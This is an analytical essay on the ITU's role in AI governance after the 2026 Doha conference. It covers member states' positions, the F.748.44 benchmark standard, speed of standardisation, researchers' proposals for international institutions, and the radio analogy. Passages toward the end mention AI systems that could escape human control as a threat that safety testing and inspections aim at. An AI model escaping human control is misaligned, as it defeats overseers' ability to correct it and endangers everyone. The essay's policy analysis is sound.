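The EU wanted ITU to carry on much as before. The Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), which ministers approved in June, calls for an ITU that is "focused on its mandate" and avoids duplicating other organisations. The EU supported ITU's work with other UN agencies on trustworthy uses of AI for sustainable development, such as the AI for Good summits. The wording closely follows the broadest clause of Resolution 214 and adds no new task.

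The EU also wanted ITU's decisions to be consistent with existing regulation, and mentioned its own AI Act. It wanted no increase, even for inflation, in the unit that determines what member states pay. A government can reasonably like AI for Good and not want to pay more for it, but this leaves the summit dependent on sponsors.

The United States proposed no change to the Constitution or the Convention. The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) argues that states can change ITU's direction more easily by revising resolutions. By that reasoning, states could expand or reduce ITU's role in AI by revising Resolution 214. ITU's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), the index of the American submissions, lists 14 additions, including a revision of the strategic plan and a proposal on satellite filings. One addition has no title, and none of the other 13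 titles mentions Resolution 214 or AI.

American officials had been more outspoken about the internet. In February, Arielle Roth, head of the government's telecommunications policy agency, said the United States would fight any move to make ITU an internet regulator, according to Convergencialatina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026). She also backed Bogdan-Martin's re-election. The Internet Society shared the concern about the internet. It also wanted AI studies kept within ITU's technical remit and opposed making cybersecurity a priority in the strategic plan.

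Russia and several other former Soviet states coordinate their ITU positions through the Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC). RCC's *58th Meeting of the Working Group on Cooperation with the ITU* (2026) lists the "opportunities and risks" of AI as a theme of proposals the group considered in July. A Cuban delegation joined the meeting. The proposals were for new or revised resolutions, and the announcement mentions no AI treaty. The word "risks" suggests an interest in more than network efficiency, but a theme heading is weak evidence of this.

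In their CEPA article, Alexander and Farmer warned that authoritarian countries would push at Doha to expand ITU's remit and "launch a new treaty-making process to establish global AI rules". They named no proposal to that effect. A treaty dispute did develop before the conference, but it concerned the existing telecommunication regulations, which the EU and the Internet Society opposed reopening.

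A reopened telecommunications treaty could in principle have included rules on AI. Neither the RCC's announced themes nor the published accounts of the disputes before Doha include a proposal for an AI treaty, though another state may have submitted one. Alexander and Farmer were right that some governments wanted more treaty-making at ITU, but evidence that those governments wanted it for AI is missing.

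### What the conference agreed

Of the 179 states present in Doha, 158 signed the Final Acts. IT-Online gave the figure for 2022 as 157, so the level of support was ordinary, unlike in Dubai in 2012, when states split openly. Some of the 21 delegations that attended without signing may have lacked the authority to sign, so the missing signatures do not necessarily mean that those states objected to the text on AI or to anything else.

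The final text on AI is not public because it is part of the provisional Final Acts, which CircleID found to be restricted. So outsiders cannot yet tell whether states revised Resolution 214 and, if so, whether they kept its limits. ITU will probably publish the new text, since it published the 2022 resolution in full.

Taken literally, the summary that Gibson reported would modestly expand ITU's mandate. It links international AI standards to "more efficient, resilient" ICTs, which is very close to the existing mandate. But it also includes promoting "the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies" and helping developing countries benefit from AI, without restricting either to telecommunications.

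In 2022, IT-Online's list of the conference's key decisions included one on "applying artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for good". That decision was Resolution 214, which repeatedly refers to telecommunications, so there is some reason not to take the phrase literally.

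## Whether ITU could help make advanced AI safer

ITU could affect the safety of advanced AI without new powers if the companies that build it followed ITU's standards. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of ITU's standardization bureau, made a similar argument at the 2026 AI for Good summit, calling international standards the most practical entry point for cooperation on governing AI, according to Stokel-Walker.

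The argument that ITU could help make advanced AI safer depends on three premises. The first is that states can agree on technical standards even when they cannot agree on rules. The second is that developers and buyers will follow ITU's standards and not just those of other bodies. The third is that the standards will address the dangers of advanced AI, which safety researchers say include systems that help with weapons and cyberattacks or escape human control.

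In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. ITU, ISO and IEC replied the next month that standards could help secure human oversight and accountability. *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025), a report on AI standards from the World Internet Conference in Beijing, describes the exchange.

Recommendation F.748.44, which ITU approved in March 2025, is a good test of all three premises. Its promoters call it the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents.

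### What F.748.44 specifies

ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (F.748.44, 2025) is a framework for building benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a method of scoring the results. It begins with the abilities to test, the datasets, the method and the testing tool. It then sets requirements under six headings: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. The last part covers automated and manual evaluation, and an appendix gives examples of use. The datasets include multiple-choice and open questions at several levels of difficulty, according to ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*.

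The stated purpose is commercial. ITU says the standard makes models easier to compare, helps companies improve them and helps users choose between them.

None of the six headings mentions safety, dangerous abilities or human control. Reliability and robustness matter for safety, since a hospital would not want a model that fails when someone rephrases a question. But a model could become more dangerous as it improves under all six headings, because better reasoning also helps in planning a cyberattack. The scores could show a buyer that a model is capable, but very little about how people might misuse it.

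ITU's later work is somewhat closer to what safety researchers worry about. In December 2025 it approved F.748.77, a general framework for assessing foundation models. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* lists security among the framework's criteria, and says the criteria are meant to show how models cope with hostile inputs and whether they can operate safely in practice. In the same month, ITU's security study group told other standards committees about new work on a security benchmark in *LS/o on new work item of XSTR.AI-GSB* (2025). But security usually means protecting a system from attackers, and a model can also do harm when nobody is attacking it.

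Much of the other testing work is about performance. In ITU's *Performance evaluation methods for large language model inference service* (2025), three Chinese institutions proposed a standard that includes measures such as how quickly a model starts to answer. A seminar on benchmarks at the 2026 summit focused on declining model performance and automated testing, according to RCC's *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026).

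ITU's wide membership could help make AI safer in languages with little training data, a neglected problem. The UN's scientific panel found that AI performs less well and less safely in many of these languages. Future Ethics' *UN AI for Good 2026* (2026) repeats an example from the panel's preliminary report, in which AI translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. ITU could use a standard to ask companies to test a model in every language in which they offer it, and member states could supply speakers and test questions. Such testing would make AI safer for many people, though it would do little about the most extreme risks.

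### Who wrote it

ITU names four editors of F.748.44, Xu Han, Sun Li, Yuntao Wang and Qing Liu, but doesn't name their employers. The last two are probably the same Yuntao Wang and Qing Liu who appear in the World Internet Conference report, which lists Wang as working for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research institute, and Liu for China Telecom. Stokel-Walker reports that CAICT leads the effort to turn F.748.44 into a working test system. The leaders of ITU's new group on embodied AI are Chinese.

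China issued a national standard for evaluating large models 16 days before ITU approved F.748.44. The Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (2025) divides its measures into understanding and generation, which are also the first two headings in the ITU text. The similarity could be due to overlapping authors, or to this being an obvious way to divide the subject. There is no direct evidence that one text came from the other.

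Stokel-Walker worries that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe and capable. The usual reply is that ITU's study groups are also open to other countries and their companies, and that China leads because it took part. Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom, who chairs the security study group, complained at the summit that Western executives no longer know what ITU is. Of the Chinese he said, "they have planned it, they have organized themselves."

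That answer is fair for a large American or European company. The World Internet Conference says that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI send experts to standards bodies, listing ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE, but it does not say which companies send experts to which bodies. The answer is weaker for poor countries, which often lack the money and expertise to influence the working groups, as the same report acknowledges. It does not help an outside safety researcher who wanted to comment on the draft, because ITU restricted access to it.

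Chinese leadership is not in itself a reason to distrust F.748.44, and nothing in its six headings looks specific to China. For safety, a lack of interest from the American companies that build many of the most capable models would be a more serious problem, because a test method they neither help write nor use can't do much to make those models safer.

Interest in safety work at ITU extends beyond China. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), a regional body of governments, drew up a common proposal for a new resolution on the subject. APT's *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector* names a Chinese expert as its lead, assisted by others from India, Malaysia and Iran. The proposal's title limits the work to AI "safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications/ICTs", so even its supporters were not asking ITU to cover advanced AI in general.

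It is unclear what became of the proposal. None of the three AI resolutions that ITU cited in March 2026 is devoted to safety, though the 2024 text's mention of trustworthiness may reflect part of the idea.

### Who would follow it

There is little public evidence that leading developers test their models against F.748.44 or that buyers ask them to. Its backers describe the test system they are building as global public infrastructure, but the organisers of a July 2026 workshop on the subject called the event an "open, exploratory discussion".

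Philippe Metzger, who heads IEC, told the summit that following standards brings companies credibility, access to markets and easier finance. But the AI standards with the most legal and commercial weight come from ISO and IEC rather than ITU. The EU asked its own standards bodies to write the technical standards that support its AI Act. By June 2025 their joint committee had published 15 standards, 12 of them taken from ISO and IEC, according to the World Internet Conference. Britain's national standards body sells training and certification for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations manage AI.

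ITU's tests have better prospects in China, in developing countries and among telecommunications companies. China's revised rules allow it to turn ITU standards into national ones, and developing countries often adopt international standards because writing their own is expensive. During the Doha conference, ITU and the operators' association GSMA signed a letter of intent on open AI for telecoms, though it is non-binding and has no funding or timeline yet (de Looper, 2026, *GSMA and ITU sign letter of intent on telecom AI*).

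Even China, the country most active in ITU's model testing, is not currently relying on ITU for AI safety. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that Chinese authorities have begun building their own benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false answers. They could bring it to ITU later, as countries often do with national standards.

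F.748.44 shows that states can let a standard through when it contains little to object to, but safety standards are harder to agree on. The World Internet Conference finds that standards for AI safety and governance advance more slowly than those for performance, partly because the major economies take different approaches to them and need longer to negotiate. This puts the first and third premises in tension, since the more directly a standard addressed the dangers of advanced AI, the less likely states would be to agree on it quickly.

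### Whether ITU is fast enough

ITU registered the F.748.44 project in June 2024. The study group agreed on the draft on 24 January 2025, and ITU records final approval on 16 March. The process took just under nine months, which is quick for an international standard.

The more general F.748.77 took much longer. ITU registered it in August 2023, approved it 28 months later, and published it three months after that. Both standards went through the faster of ITU-T's two procedures, an online process meant for technical subjects. Texts that affect policy or regulation take the traditional route, which requires formally consulting member states. ITU's *电信标准化局第24号通函* (2025), a circular to governments, opened such a consultation on two drafts in April 2025 so that a meeting in October could approve them. The approval stage alone took about six months, and a safety standard that governments might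 write into law would probably have to take the traditional route too.

AI benchmarks can lose most of their usefulness in less time than that. Researchers released GPQA, a prominent set of very difficult science questions, in November 2023, three months after ITU registered F.748.77. By the time ITU approved the standard, the best models were answering over 90 per cent of GPQA's main subset correctly, well above the score of human experts.

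The comparison is a little unfair, because F.748.44 is a framework, and testers can replace an easy reasoning test with a harder one and still follow it. ITU can also add standards as the technology changes, and it already has one on the abilities of AI agents, F.748.46. Still, Seizo Onoe, who directs the standardization bureau, accepts that there is a problem in *AI for Good 2026* (2026): "Agentic AI is moving very fast. Standards need to keep pace."

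However, a framework stays current by leaving the details to others, and the details matter most in safety testing. Testers have to decide which dangerous abilities to look for, how much effort to put into eliciting them, and which results should delay a model's release. They may need to revise these decisions with each new generation of models. ITU could usefully standardise how testers document and report their tests, but it is too slow to choose the tests.

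### What safety researchers want from an international body

Researchers concerned with advanced AI have spent years designing international institutions for it. In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon argued that international standards could spread safe practices between countries and laboratories, and he urged researchers to take part in the work of ISO, IEC and IEEE. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues considered four possible bodies: one to build scientific consensus, one to set standards and monitor compliance, one to widen access to the technology, and one to bring researchers together to work on safety.

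*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. States would refuse certain AI-related trade with any country that failed to enforce the agreed standards. *International AI Institutions* (Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, 2023) reviewed the literature and sorted the proposals into seven models, including scientific bodies, enforcement agencies and schemes for sharing benefits. Neither work built its plans around ITU.

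More recent proposals are often tougher. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty requiring close oversight of any model training that uses more than a set amount of computing power. National AI safety institutes would jointly supervise audits and could halt development if the risks were too high. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the agency that inspects nuclear sites and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons as two of its models.

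Some of the testing work has begun without a treaty. Several countries' institutes have formed a network and tested AI agents together, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), and in February 2026 the network published points of agreement on automated evaluation. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that formal standards could provide a common baseline for comparing evaluations. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a discussion of the year's meetings, Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff broadly agree that independent evaluation should extend beyond the institutes.

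The table compares the main functions in these proposals with ITU's present abilities.

| Function | Existing or proposed home | What ITU can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The UN's scientific panel | Help to run the panel's secretariat, but not write its findings |
| Model testing | The network of safety institutes | Write voluntary test methods, so far mainly for performance |
| Verification | An inspection agency like the one for nuclear sites | Nothing for AI, though it examines radio filings |
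| Enforcement | A treaty body that could halt development, or trade limits on uncertified countries | Nothing for AI |

The last column is inferred from ITU's powers, because few safety researchers mention ITU, and those who do usually say little. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) includes ITU in a survey of international efforts, as the convener of a summit on innovative uses of AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group that works on risks from advanced AI, lists ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) among its publications. That suggests some collaboration, but not that the group wants ITU to have more authority.

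One proposal would give ITU an indirect role. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, recommends that the Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel together produce a common framework for testing the most advanced models. As part of the joint secretariat for both bodies, ITU could organise the negotiations and later turn parts of the framework into standards, while others supplied the expertise on dangerous abilities.

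The most direct discussion of ITU and AI safety comes from a consultant, Gregory Francis of Access Partnership. In *The UN's AI Leadership*, published on CircleID in June 2024, he wrote that ITU had just taken on a mandate to coordinate AI safety worldwide, because the industry and other UN agencies were present and did not object. He thought the role suited the UN, but feared that cautious governments would use it to slow AI down. A reader, Anthony Rutkowski, replied that few countries take part in ITU's work and that the important work happens elsewhere. Francis overstated the mandate, since ITU's member states have never adopted one in those terms. The researchers' silence about ITU fits Rutkowski's view better, though some may not have considered ITU.

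### Why states obey the radio rules

ITU's supporters can point out that it already governs radio, a powerful technology, across rival states. Most governments follow the Radio Regulations most of the time, even though ITU can't force them to. Supporters can argue that the same approach might work for AI.

ITU coordination works for radio mainly because breaking the rules is usually self-defeating. If two neighbouring countries use the same frequency near their border, the signals interfere and users in both countries lose service. Each government is therefore better off with a common plan, even if it distrusts the other. Violations are also fairly easy to find, because a transmitter has to send out a signal to work.

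The system is much weaker when a state causes interference deliberately. In 2024 several European countries complained to ITU about signals from Russia that were disrupting their satellites. ITU's Radio Regulations Board asked Russia to stop but could not force it to.

Competition over advanced AI can give states an incentive to skip safety tests. A country that skips a costly test may get a stronger model sooner and keep most of the benefit, while people everywhere share the risk. Its rivals then have a reason to skip the test as well. A frequency plan does not have this problem, because no country gains from interference with its own broadcasts.

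The worst risks could bring governments' incentives closer together. An AI system that escaped human control would endanger even the country that built it, so every government should want to prevent that. But governments disagree about how likely it is, and they can't learn from frequent small failures as they can with radio. Even a government that took the danger seriously would want proof that others were holding back. Countries can't detect a neighbour training a model the way they can detect its radio transmissions, which is why so many proposals include inspections or limits on computing power.

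The analogy fits best where AI systems have to deal with one another. At the 2026 summit ITU started a focus group on how AI agents should prove their identity. Its backers include Huawei, China Mobile, the French defence company Thales, and the French and Korean governments. If banks and websites turned away agents without a recognised identity, a company that ignored the standard would hurt its own customers, much as an operator with a badly tuned transmitter does. Such a standard could also help investigators trace an agent that caused damage, although it would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model.
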